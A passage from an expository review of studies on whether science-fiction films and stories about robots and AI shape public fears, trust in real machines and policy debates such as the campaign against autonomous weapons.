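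Mara and Appel ran their experiment at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria, where 75 people met the Telenoid for the first time. Each person was randomly assigned to first read a short story with the Telenoid as its main character, a leaflet of facts about it, or nothing. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the Telenoid's operator didn't know what each visitor had read, so he couldn't unknowingly be friendlier to one group.

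People who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. They also saw it as more human, which Mara and Appel think explains the result. By Mori's account, seeming more human could have made the robot eerier, so the story may have moved readers' impression of it past the uncanny valley. According to OnFiction, these readers also found the robot more appealing and felt more comfortable with it.

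The leaflet is the best feature of the museum study's design because it tests the facts without a story. The *Robot and Frank* study had no such comparison, so it can't show whether the story or the information made the difference. At the museum, the facts alone didn't help. But each group had only about 25 people, they read about the same robot they were about to meet, and they gave their ratings at the museum, not weeks later. A person also spoke through the robot, so the visitors were partly judging a human conversation.

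Both experiments suggest that fiction can make a strange machine feel more familiar, which fits Kirby's view that films can help a technology along. But a story may have less influence when its setting is far from ordinary life. Appel and colleagues describe work by the psychologist David Rapp and others, who planted information in stories and then gave readers a general-knowledge quiz. Readers of fantastic stories used the planted information in their answers, but less than readers of stories with more everyday settings. This partly supports both Kitzinger and the people who worry about films, because readers carried some information over from fantasy but were more careful with it.

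### Calling a weapon a killer robot

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion about banning autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban often call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse them of using films to scare people. Young and Carpenter published their experiment in 2018 and summarized it for general readers on Good Authority, a political science site.

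Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. The survey varied in two ways. Some people read about "killer robots", while others read about autonomous weapons in neutral words. Half the sample answered the film questions before the weapons questions, and the other half answered them afterwards. The order tests priming, because someone who has just ticked *The Terminator* on a list has the film in mind when the weapons come up.

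The label made no difference to opposition. Carpenter had reported the same in an earlier survey, in which support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether the question used its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, or a drier description. Asking about films first also made no significant difference in the sample as a whole.

These null results are stronger evidence than the one for *Robot and Frank*, but they don't rule out small effects. With two groups of 500, the margin of error on a difference between percentages is about six points, so an effect of ten points would probably have shown up, but one of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

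Among the people who had seen the most science fiction, the order of the questions did matter. Those who went through the list of films first were more opposed to the weapons than similar fans who went through it later. Because the order was random, this comes close to experimental evidence that reminding fans of films can change their answers. But these fans were a small part of the sample, and researchers who look for effects in several subgroups will sometimes find one by chance. Also, half of the fans listed their films after thinking about weapons, which may have helped them remember a robot film they would otherwise have forgotten.

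Young and Carpenter also found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, whatever the order of the questions. They describe this as a strong effect among fans, but it is only an association, because people were not randomly assigned to watch science fiction such as *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*. Fans may differ from other people in age, sex, politics or interest in military technology.

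The relationship seems to differ in other surveys. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary findings that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, while in Brewer and colleagues' data, science-fiction viewing on its own predicted almost no difference in support for AI. These results are all compatible, because a person can love *WALL-E* and still not want a machine to decide whom to shoot. But they make it hard to believe that science fiction pushes its fans towards one general opinion of machines.

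Young and Carpenter also invited people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction as a reason for fearing such weapons. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and the researchers conclude that worry about the weapons themselves explains the opposition better than scary language does.

### Skynet beside a sentence about AI

Journalists who illustrate a story about AI with the Terminator assume that the picture affects readers. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with an experiment in the first round of Brewer's panel survey, in March 2020.

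Everyone read a definition of AI, and the statements and pictures shown with it were assigned at random. Some people read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. For the pictures, one group saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly robots made by real companies, a third saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and a fourth saw none. Each of the sixteen combinations had about 120 people. Participants then answered the panel's three questions about support for AI and received a score from 0 to 4.

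The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. This null result is more trustworthy than the one from the 56 students because about 500 people saw each kind of picture, which gave the experiment a good chance of detecting a 0.16-point difference. The words had a small effect. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59, and people who read the alarming one scored 2.41. People who read neither scored 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group.

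The words and pictures interacted slightly. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and the Echo with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may find a picture ambiguous until they read a sentence that frames it.

The gap of 0.48 is less impressive than it looks because it is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. If neither words nor pictures had any effect, chance alone would put the top and bottom of sixteen groups of this size about 0.3 apart. The statistical test for the combination of words and pictures allows for this, and its result is still significant (p = .01), but the combinations account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

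The result fits poorly with the theory that vivid examples sway opinion by coming easily to mind. A picture of the Terminator should be a vivid reminder, yet it changed people's opinions only when a sentence was already pushing them in the same direction. But a logo and two stills are a much weaker stimulus than a film. Some people in the survey may not have recognized Ultron, and a still leaves out much of what makes the Terminator frightening, such as his relentless pursuit.

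A longer text doesn't seem to have much more effect. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave students news articles that presented AI as progress, as a danger, as both or as neither. The article that presented it as both left students with stronger positive feelings, but she found no other clear effect on their emotions, perceptions or opinions. Some students mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films when they wrote about AI in their own words, yet the articles about danger didn't make students more hostile to AI.

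### *The Hunger Games* and armed rebellion

The best evidence that fiction can change opinions comes from outside AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, with 272 adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and more than 700 students. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a girl rises against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. Others read and watched nothing. All of them then rated how far various actions against an unjust government could be justified, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

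Across the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 among people who had just been exposed to *The Hunger Games* and 20 among those who hadn't. The averages for violent protest were 27 and 21. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience didn't rise, but they were already above 70 in both groups. In the first experiment, *Divergent*, another dystopian series for young adults, had much the same effect, so the result isn't specific to one story.

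In Jones and Paris's second experiment, one group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which have car chases and fights but no tyrant. According to the researchers' account in Good Authority, these viewers were not significantly more willing to justify violence than people who watched nothing, so the story of rebellion apparently mattered, not the fighting. In the third experiment, a group read and watched news about the anti-government protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, with tear gas and injured protesters. The news had little effect on opinions, though the events were real and the subject was much the same as in the fiction.

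The experiments also have weaknesses. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests for these ratings, which look for a change only in the expected direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. In the third experiment, the ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion were each about five points higher after *The Hunger Games* than after no story, but neither difference was significant even on that test. The difference from the news group was clearer. People answered straight after reading and watching, so the experiments don't show how much of the change remained a week later.

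The seven-point effect of *The Hunger Games* on a 100-point scale would be 0.28 of a point on the five-point scale that the students used after *Robot and Frank*. With 56 people, the chance of detecting a change that size is about one in five, and raising it to four in five would take about 350 people. A film could therefore influence opinion about robots as much as *The Hunger Games* influenced opinion about rebellion, and an experiment like Appel's would probably miss it.

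Gloomy films do not necessarily make people gloomy about everything. People exposed to *The Hunger Games* trusted politicians no less than other people did, although the politicians in the story are cruel. Their opinions did change on the story's central question, whether violence against a tyrant can be right. If films about androids work the same way, each one's effect would depend on what viewers take it to be about. Someone who leaves *Alien* thinking about the Company might trust employers less and feel much the same about machines.

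### The trial that is still missing

Nobody seems to have run a large trial of a full-length film about an android. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) describes the effects of frightening AI stories on lay people's view of the future as under-researched. Recent experimenters have tended to vary the wording of short texts, which are cheaper than films. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, people answer questions about AI, read one of five packets and answer again. Four describe an AI system in either humanlike or plainer language. The fifth, "Doomsday", contains articles about severe risks to society.

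A film trial could likewise question people both before and after viewing. People differ so much to begin with that it is easier to detect a change in each person than a difference between two groups. The trial would also need several android films, since any single one may be unusual. In *Alien* the android's owner is to blame, in *Ex Machina* a man who helped the android is left locked in a house, and *Romulus* shows the same android before and after someone changes his directive. The control group could watch an equally frightening film without machines, such as one about a shark, so that fear alone couldn't explain the result.

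Future experiments would need to measure more than liking and disliking. None of these experiments asked factual questions about AI, such as whether companies already use it to screen job applicants, so none can show that a film made people's beliefs about AI less accurate. They also didn't observe what people did afterwards, such as whether they took a program's advice. The longest follow-up was about two weeks.

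A frightening film also creates a dropout problem that *Robot and Frank* didn't. Some people would walk out or skip the second survey, probably those who disliked the film most. The people left in the android group would then be harder to upset than those in the control group, and random assignment would no longer ensure that the groups were alike. Researchers can reduce the problem by following up with everyone they assigned, including those who left, but only if those people agree to answer.

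Choosing a film is also difficult. Appel and colleagues excluded anyone who had seen or heard of their films. With *The Terminator*, that rule would exclude nearly every adult in the United States. Researchers could use an obscure film, but people who complain that films mislead the public mostly mean famous ones. If researchers used a famous film without excluding anyone, they would mostly learn how another viewing affects people who have known the story for years.

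## What people can imagine and what they expect

People who have known *The Terminator* for years can't serve as a fresh audience for an experiment, but they can tell an interviewer how they draw on the film. Vicsek and Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, used interviews and distinguished expectation from imagination, which surveys often combine. An expectation is what a person thinks is likely to happen, while imagination covers anything they can picture and describe, whether or not they think it likely.

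People can describe how they would spend a lottery jackpot without expecting to win one. They can also expect medicine to improve over the next fifty years without being able to describe a single new treatment. A frightening film could therefore leave a viewer's expectations unchanged and still supply the only future of AI that the viewer can describe.

### Sixty students in Budapest

The project covered 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23. Thirty gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, after it. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT. Interviewers invited the students to imagine a bad future and a good future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without judging how likely either was. In a separate part of the conversation, the interviewers asked what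 the students expected to happen.

The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One described a world in flames, people running from robots, and finally a machine dictatorship with the surviving humans in small settlements. He added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand in this way and trusted the interviewer to know the plot.

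The students described good futures more vaguely than bad ones. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others talked about robots that wash dishes, or houses that obey spoken commands. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the good one was. One student in that smaller group explained that he wanted the good future to happen, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that wishful thinking also led some of the others to overestimate how well they could describe it. They call this difference in how well students described the two futures the AI futures imagination gap.

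The bad futures were also larger in scale, with conscious machines, uprisings and the collapse of civilization, while the good ones looked much like the present with fewer chores.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only 15 said they liked the genre, so at least 35 of the other 45 brought it up too. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had cited it during the interview. Those seven may still be right, because a person can mention *The Terminator* to say that AI won't turn out that way.

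When discussing what would really happen, most students thought the films exaggerated something true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The rest were in between, like the student who found a little truth in all of the films but said it was "terribly amplified". Students tended to put the extreme scenarios 100 to 200 years away, if they happened at all. They thought a moderately pleasant future with helpful robots was more achievable, though many of them could best describe the future they considered least likely.

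*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger German survey that measured both what people expected of AI and what they approved of. Each of the 1,100 respondents rated 15 short statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to 100, the statement that criminals misuse AI scored 68 for likelihood and −66 for desirability. Across all 71 statements, how likely people found a development was almost unrelated to how good they thought it would be (the correlation was 0.05). Because respondents only rated futures that the researchers had written, a survey like this can't detect an imagination gap.

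### People who never saw the film

One student in the first round never watched science fiction and had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This second-hand exposure is a problem for surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, since both groups know the plot. A small difference between them might mean that films have little influence, or that they influenced everyone long ago. People who blame the films can use second-hand exposure to explain away the weak survey results, but it also makes their claim harder to test, because a country where people watch American films has hardly any unexposed people to compare with.

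A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so unfairly negative that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If a film makes some viewers warier of AI and others more positive, the average opinion may not change, and an experiment that compares averages would miss both shifts. Researchers could look for this by checking whether opinions vary more among people who saw the film. The evidence for the boomerang effect is a few students' own accounts of how their views had formed, so it justifies little more than running that check.

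Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. They infer this from the interviews and didn't count cases of it. But Jenny Kitzinger, who argued that scientists use science fiction as an excuse for ignoring public worries, had already recorded something very similar in discussions of genetically modified (GM) crops.

### Monster carrots and tiny robots

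For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales about GM crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). One participant, Olive, said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her think that "monster carrots are going to chase us down the streets". For her, a label meant to alarm people made the whole case against the crops look silly.

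Participants named more than 40 books and films in total. As in Budapest, they mostly used the titles as shorthand. The researchers had also examined six months of British press coverage, and the most fictional of the three technologies was the least frightening.

| Technology | Press articles that referred to fiction | Where participants' ideas mostly came from | Worry in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
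| Nanotechnology | 26% | Fiction, such as *Star Trek* and *Fantastic Voyage* | Least |
| Stem cells and cloning | 13% (all human genetics) | News, with many films as well | In between |
| GM crops | 9% | News | Most |

Three technologies are too few to show that fiction calms people, but they are enough to disprove the idea that people must fear the technology with the most science fiction about it. When the facilitator pressed participants to think of fiction about GM plants, they came up with *The Day of the Triffids*, in which walking plants kill people, and "Jack and the Beanstalk". One man said he was scared of a multinational company selling farmers a crop and then the only chemicals they can use on it, not of triffids. Others distrusted the government over food because of BSE, or mad cow disease.

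Participants who thought a grim story might come true usually pointed to real events, such as the nuclear bomb or the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide. Only one group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. They mentioned science-fiction devices that could identify people on sight, and immediately linked these devices to the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other groups found the same devices merely clever, and these women might have too without that experience.

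One of the 20 groups fitted the stereotype of the misled public. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved plant stems. Their idea of human cloning came from films, and they thought a clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and even blink at the same time. After the facilitator explained the science, they concluded that fiction had misled them and asked for scientists to educate people like them. Films seem to have misled these people because they had almost no other source of information.

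Hughes and Kitzinger found that participants tended to laugh at frightening fiction and take hopeful fiction seriously. Participants pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and that surgeons had begun to transplant faces after the thriller *Face/Off* (1997) made the idea look absurd. The Budapest students, by contrast, could recall few hopeful stories of any kind. These findings are compatible, because people can want a gadget like *Star Trek*'s phone without knowing anything about how people live in the twenty-third century. The students' good futures were also full of gadgets, but they couldn't describe a society they would like to live in.

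In both studies people were talking to researchers, and most of the British participants presented themselves as intelligent viewers who could tell fact from fiction. Several thought children or less mature people might be easier to fool. Hughes and Kitzinger warn against taking such statements at face value, since people who say they don't believe anything in the newspapers often go on to quote them.

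### Do films cause the imagination gap?

Vicsek and Pinter argue that science fiction gives people ready-made plots, turning points and roles for a bad future but very few for a good one. When the students did mention a film in describing a good future, they chose *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and had to use the agreeable parts of stories that go wrong. In *Elysium* (2013), machines cure any illness, but only for rich people on a space station, and *Her* ends with a man losing the AI he loves.

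The gap might also exist without the films. In a literature review, Pintér traces the fear of artificial beings to myths much older than cinema. He also argues that world wars, dictatorships that began as utopian projects and the threat of nuclear war made hopeful futures hard to believe in. He considers *Star Trek* about the only strong mainstream example left. On that account, the same history makes good futures difficult for film-makers and their audiences. One of the students offered a simpler explanation, that a story in which everybody is satisfied has less potential for drama.

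The British groups support these doubts, because they could describe a bad future for GM food, with a few companies in control, with almost no help from fiction. Vicsek and Pinter asked only about AI and robots. A good test would ask the same people to imagine good and bad futures for AI and for a technology with no famous film, such as a new kind of battery. If the gap were just as wide for batteries, films could hardly be the cause.

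They think the gap matters because people need to picture a good future to demand it. One student complained that "we're not developing technology for a future we want". To help people picture one, they propose backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. The argument is reasonable, but people can also act together just to stop something bad, as countries did when they removed lead from petrol. The interviews don't show that students with a wider gap were less willing to support a policy or more willing to accept whatever companies build.

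The habit of placing disasters 100 to 200 years away may matter more in practice. Psychologists have found that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem remote. Films use both distant and near dates. *The Matrix* is set around 2199, while Kyle Reese in *The Terminator* comes back from 2029. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is even roughly right in warning of extinction within a decade, the students felt safer than they should have.

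### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round of Budapest interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several mentioned Siri but didn't regard it as real AI. Films were often their main reference for thinking about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that a machine wouldn't produce genuine art in the foreseeable future. By the second round that assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

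After using AI, some students thought that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, there might be some truth in the films. Others felt that trying it had shown them how exaggerated the films were.

The second 30 students were different people from the first 30, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind. Vicsek and Pinter describe the shift without giving counts. Neither group was a random sample of Hungarian students, and even if both had been, with only 30 students in each, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. The students were also young, educated and living in a capital city. A sixty-year-old who has never used a chatbot may still think about AI much as the first group did.

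### Whether concern follows films, news or use

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT came out. It had jumped to 52 per cent by early August 2023, then barely moved, with 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

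The timing of film releases doesn't fit this pattern well. *The Matrix Resurrections* opened in December 2021, and a year later concern had not changed. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain came out during the jump in concern, but decades of earlier films with AI villains had not caused a similar jump. Old films might still have influenced how people reacted to the news. To show that, a survey would have to find that concern rose faster in 2023 among people who knew the films well, but the panel that Brewer and colleagues followed ended in 2020.

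Personal use doesn't match the trend in concern much better. According to Pew, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2025, while concern stayed level. Use might have reassured some people and alarmed others, as it did in Budapest.

News coverage fits the timing best. ChatGPT was covered heavily between the two polls, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that newspaper headlines about AI became more numerous and more negative after ChatGPT's launch. But coverage continued after 2023, so the amount of news can't be the only thing driving concern.

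Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, compared how news about AI and personal use of it relate to concern about misinformation. They surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023 about the 2024 presidential election, and about 83 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that people would use AI to spread misinformation. Each step up a seven-step scale of how often someone saw news about AI was associated with 1.28 times the odds of being concerned. For a typical respondent, that is a rise from about 83 to about 87 per cent. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT had 1.04 times the odds of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got their AI news from television were more concerned, especially those over 65.

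The link between AI news and concern is not clear-cut. Yan and colleagues counted people who answered "don't know" as not concerned, and these people made up more than two-fifths of that group. Someone who sees no news about AI may never have heard of the problem, so part of the link could be awareness. Worried people may also seek out news about what worries them. In Brewer's 2020 panel, people who followed the news tended to support AI more. The two surveys asked about different things, but the change of direction is what we would expect if the news had become gloomier.

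None of this means the concern is mistaken. A person who became more worried in 2023 because she read that experts were worried may have become better informed.

Polls in other countries suggest that national conditions matter. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports Gallup's finding that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western countries. Hollywood's films reach most of the world, so they can't easily explain why people in some countries worry so much more than people in others. Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found more support where AI seems to help people do a job, as in medical diagnosis, than where it seems to replace their judgement or threaten their rights. A poll about "AI" in general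 averages over these uses, so people who give the same answer may have different uses in mind, such as cancer scans or police cameras.

### AI companions

Films had given people a detailed picture of loving an AI, but in 2020 most Americans did not expect to become attached to a machine. In a survey by Nader and colleagues, fewer than half of even those who found screen AI realistic thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. A Budapest student said in 2021, eight years after *Her* came out, that films often show such attachments, but that she couldn't imagine an AI causing "an emotional connection in me".

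By 2026, a third of the young people in Gallup's 16-country study had used AI as a companion. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Most of these relationships seem less intense than Theodore's with Samantha in *Her*. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, and about 93 per cent of everyone surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

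These figures can't show that the Americans of 2020 were wrong about themselves. The Gallup respondents are younger, most live in other countries, and using AI as a companion may involve much less than an emotional relationship. A closer comparison is Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which found that 27 per cent of American adults who are online have significant emotional or social involvement with such bots. Its question still differs from the one in 2020, since it is about what people do rather than what they thought they could do.

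The German respondents were similarly doubtful about having an AI in the family. Of the 71 statements, they rated it least likely that AI would help people have better relationships, and second least likely that AI would be a family member. Yet they gave the second-highest desirability rating to AI as a conversation partner in elderly care.

Young people may now form ideas of AI by using it before they see films about it. The 15-year-olds in the Gallup survey were about 11 when ChatGPT came out, and many of them may have talked to an AI before they were old enough to watch *The Terminator*.

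## Trust in real machines and decisions about them

A wrong idea from a film does harm only when a viewer acts on it. The last claim in the argument against the films is that people do act on such ideas, by avoiding useful machines, relying on bad ones or demanding the wrong laws.

Trust here means willingness to rely on a machine. A patient who refuses a diagnostic program that would have found her cancer trusts it too little, and a driver who falls asleep in a car that can't drive itself trusts it too much. The right amount depends on the machine and the job. The *Alien* films show both mistakes. The crew rely on Ash, who hides his orders from them, and Ripley later shuns Bishop, who is harmless.

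Films could lead people to trust real robots too much or too little. Viewers who expect a robot to talk like C-3PO may rely on it too soon and then give up on it in disappointment, while those who expect the Terminator may avoid robots altogether.

### A robot that asks for directions

The Interactive Urban Robot (IURO) was designed to find its way through a city by stopping pedestrians to ask for directions. *The Good, The Bad, The Weird* (Bruckenberger, Weiss and colleagues, 2013) reports three small studies in Austria on how people who knew film robots would judge it.

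In the first study, five people watched clips of four film robots and a video of IURO, then discussed them. The researchers had classed the film robots by behaviour, with WALL-E and the Terminator of *Terminator 2* as good and David from *A.I.* as bad. David's label is strange, since he wants only his mother's love, and it shows how much the classification depends on the scene a researcher picks. The five thought IURO talked and interacted worse than the film robots, and one called robots "iron idiots", but all five still wanted to meet it.

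The researchers then interviewed 15 passers-by who had met IURO in the street or watched someone else do so. None was worried about safety. But people who are afraid of robots are likely to keep away from them, so these interviews can't show how many people avoided IURO.

The third study was an online survey of 58 people, mainly students, who watched a video of the robot with a pedestrian. Of these, 57 per cent thought real robots might one day be as perfect as those in films, and 41 per cent (24 people) thought it possible that highly developed robots would turn against humanity. Yet 81 per cent (47 people) would have had no safety concerns about meeting IURO, including at least 13 of the 24 who thought an uprising possible. Those people apparently judged this robot separately from robots in general.

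People who said fiction had shaped their opinion of robots the most gave more favourable answers than people who named documentaries or newspapers when asked which characteristics a robot *should* have. Because the question measured what people wished for, a favourable answer doesn't mean they believed existing robots were kind and reliable.

### Robots that people remember

Older people are a more practical test of avoidance, because companies hope to sell them robots that help at home. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 people with an average age of 66 and found that those who remembered more robots from films were less anxious about real ones. According to Penn State, where Sundar worked, people who sympathized with the film robots or saw them as humanlike also tended to be less anxious.

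Respondents could list up to three films. According to the university, 160 people remembered one, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. Those groups make up the whole sample of 379, so the survey can't be used to compare people who know film robots with people who don't. It shows only that people who could list three films were calmer than those who could list one, and liking technology or having a good memory may make someone more likely both to be calm and to list three films.

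In other research that Penn State reported, older people were comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers but warier of robots that make their own decisions. Sundar said they worried about losing control over the social order to robots. The researchers suggested that the media might be partly responsible, though people could easily prefer obedient robots without being influenced by films.

A later survey repeated part of the design of *The Hollywood robot syndrome* with 410 American adults of all ages. Participants first described what a robot is, mostly writing about machines that people program to perform tasks. They then named as many robots as they could from films, books and games, and watched a video of RoboThespian, a real humanoid robot with a rigid face. The number of characters they remembered had no detectable connection with how they described robots or how far they trusted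 RoboThespian. People who had felt sympathy for the characters they named were more inclined to trust RoboThespian and to accept an imaginary invitation to work with it on a project, but the link was weak, with about 7 per cent of the variation in common.

Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, looked at fear and ability together. They surveyed 433 adults, mostly young and well educated, of whom only 46 had met a robot built for social interaction. Participants remembered an average of about nine of 25 film and television robots. The researchers grouped the robots by how viewers saw them, and nine, including HAL, Ultron and the Terminator, were in the negative group.

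The more of these villains people remembered, the more they agreed with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans". Each additional villain was associated with a rise of 0.08 points on a five-point scale, so a person who remembered all nine would be expected to score about 0.7 points higher than one who remembered none. That difference is noticeable, but few people are at either extreme. Villains, heroes, news reports and contact with real robots together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

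Memories of villains did not predict general anxiety, which the survey measured with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me". The best predictor of this anxiety was a dislike of electronic devices. The statements about robots breaking free came from science-fiction plots, so remembering the plots may make the statements sound more familiar. People also answered the questions in a fixed order, and Horstmann and Krämer accept that the questions about films may have influenced later answers.

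In this study, people with more experience of robots, mostly through fiction and news reports, gave higher estimates of what robots can do. People with higher estimates were also more likely to expect robots in their daily lives. This fits the theory that films make people overrate machines, but the overrating had limits. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave robots an average of 3.56 for machine-like skills and only 1.56 for humanlike ones. Of the 433 respondents, 187 thought robots would never be more intelligent than humans, which in 2026 looks more like underrating.

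Horstmann and Krämer also interviewed 13 students, and 12 said they did not expect a robot to have a will or consciousness. Seven still mentioned the fear of robots rising against people. As in Budapest, they could describe the future in the film without expecting it to happen.

### What happens when the machine speaks

The next year the same researchers, Horstmann and Krämer (2020), tested expectations against experience in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*. In the study, 162 people, nearly all students, met Nao, a small humanoid robot. Beforehand, everyone read that Nao was very good at conversation. Half also read that it would help people with tiring jobs, and the other half read that it would surpass people and take over many of their tasks.

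Each person then sat alone with Nao. The robot tried to guess which celebrity or cartoon character the person was thinking of, and the two swapped personal details such as hobbies. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot. Nao talked fairly naturally with half the participants. With the others, it made grammatical mistakes, misheard answers and sometimes understood only "yes" or "no".

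The quality of the conversation with Nao affected people's judgments more than what they had read about it or their background, including their attitude to technology. People who met the clumsy Nao found it less sociable and less competent, and enjoyed the meeting less. People who had read that it would compete with humans also found it less sociable. Horstmann and Krämer left out 25 people who couldn't correctly say what they had read, which should have made any effect of the reading easier to detect.

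One paragraph of text is much weaker than thirty years of films. The experiment also can't separate the effect of disappointment from that of a bad conversation, because nobody had read that Nao would be poor at talking. But it suggests that a machine's behaviour can quickly outweigh a story about it. People may also like real robots better than fictional ones from the start. Mubin and Obaid's *Using video preferences to understand the human perception* compared YouTube comments and found significantly more positive ones about two real robots, Nao and Shakey, than about the murderer HAL and the hero Astro Boy.

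None of these people relied on a robot for anything that mattered. Millions of people do rely on chatbots, but researchers have hardly begun to study whether the films those people know affect their trust. The closest work concerns what people hear about a chatbot just before they use it. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told each of 310 people that a chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives, then had them talk to it about their mental health. People who had heard that it was caring found it more trustworthy and more helpful. Fewer than half of those who had heard that it was manipulative believed the description, so a warning, at least a short one, seems easier to dismiss than a recommendation.

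Too much trust in chatbots has already cost people money. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, explained that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". HAL's boast that his series never makes mistakes might encourage the same trust, but by his own account Schwartz was treating ChatGPT like ordinary software, which rarely invents court cases.

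### The campaign against killer robots

Laws can also rest on mistaken ideas about machines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since April 2013, and its critics accuse it of exploiting *The Terminator*. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. She found little evidence that fiction had influenced them.

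Her earlier article in Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), described how the campaign began. Scientists who followed real military robotics were the first to raise the alarm. One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, said in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require.

Films did affect campaigners, by holding them back. When the scientists first asked disarmament organizations for help, the organizations refused because of the hype around the subject. They feared that people would dismiss it as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. By Carpenter's reckoning, they launched their campaign six years after scientists first spoke up. This is the best evidence that a film-inspired picture changed what somebody did, and it delayed action on a danger that already worried specialists. Vicsek and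 Pinter suspected a similar effect on ordinary people.

When the organizations began campaigning, they took the name newspapers were likely to use anyway. In a reply to a reader on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter said the label had always been meant more to engage the media than to frighten the public. The campaign's mascot is a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaign members talk about "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers. According to Carpenter, the speakers who brought up science fiction at a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014 were defenders of the weapons who wanted to portray the campaign as hype. Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective.

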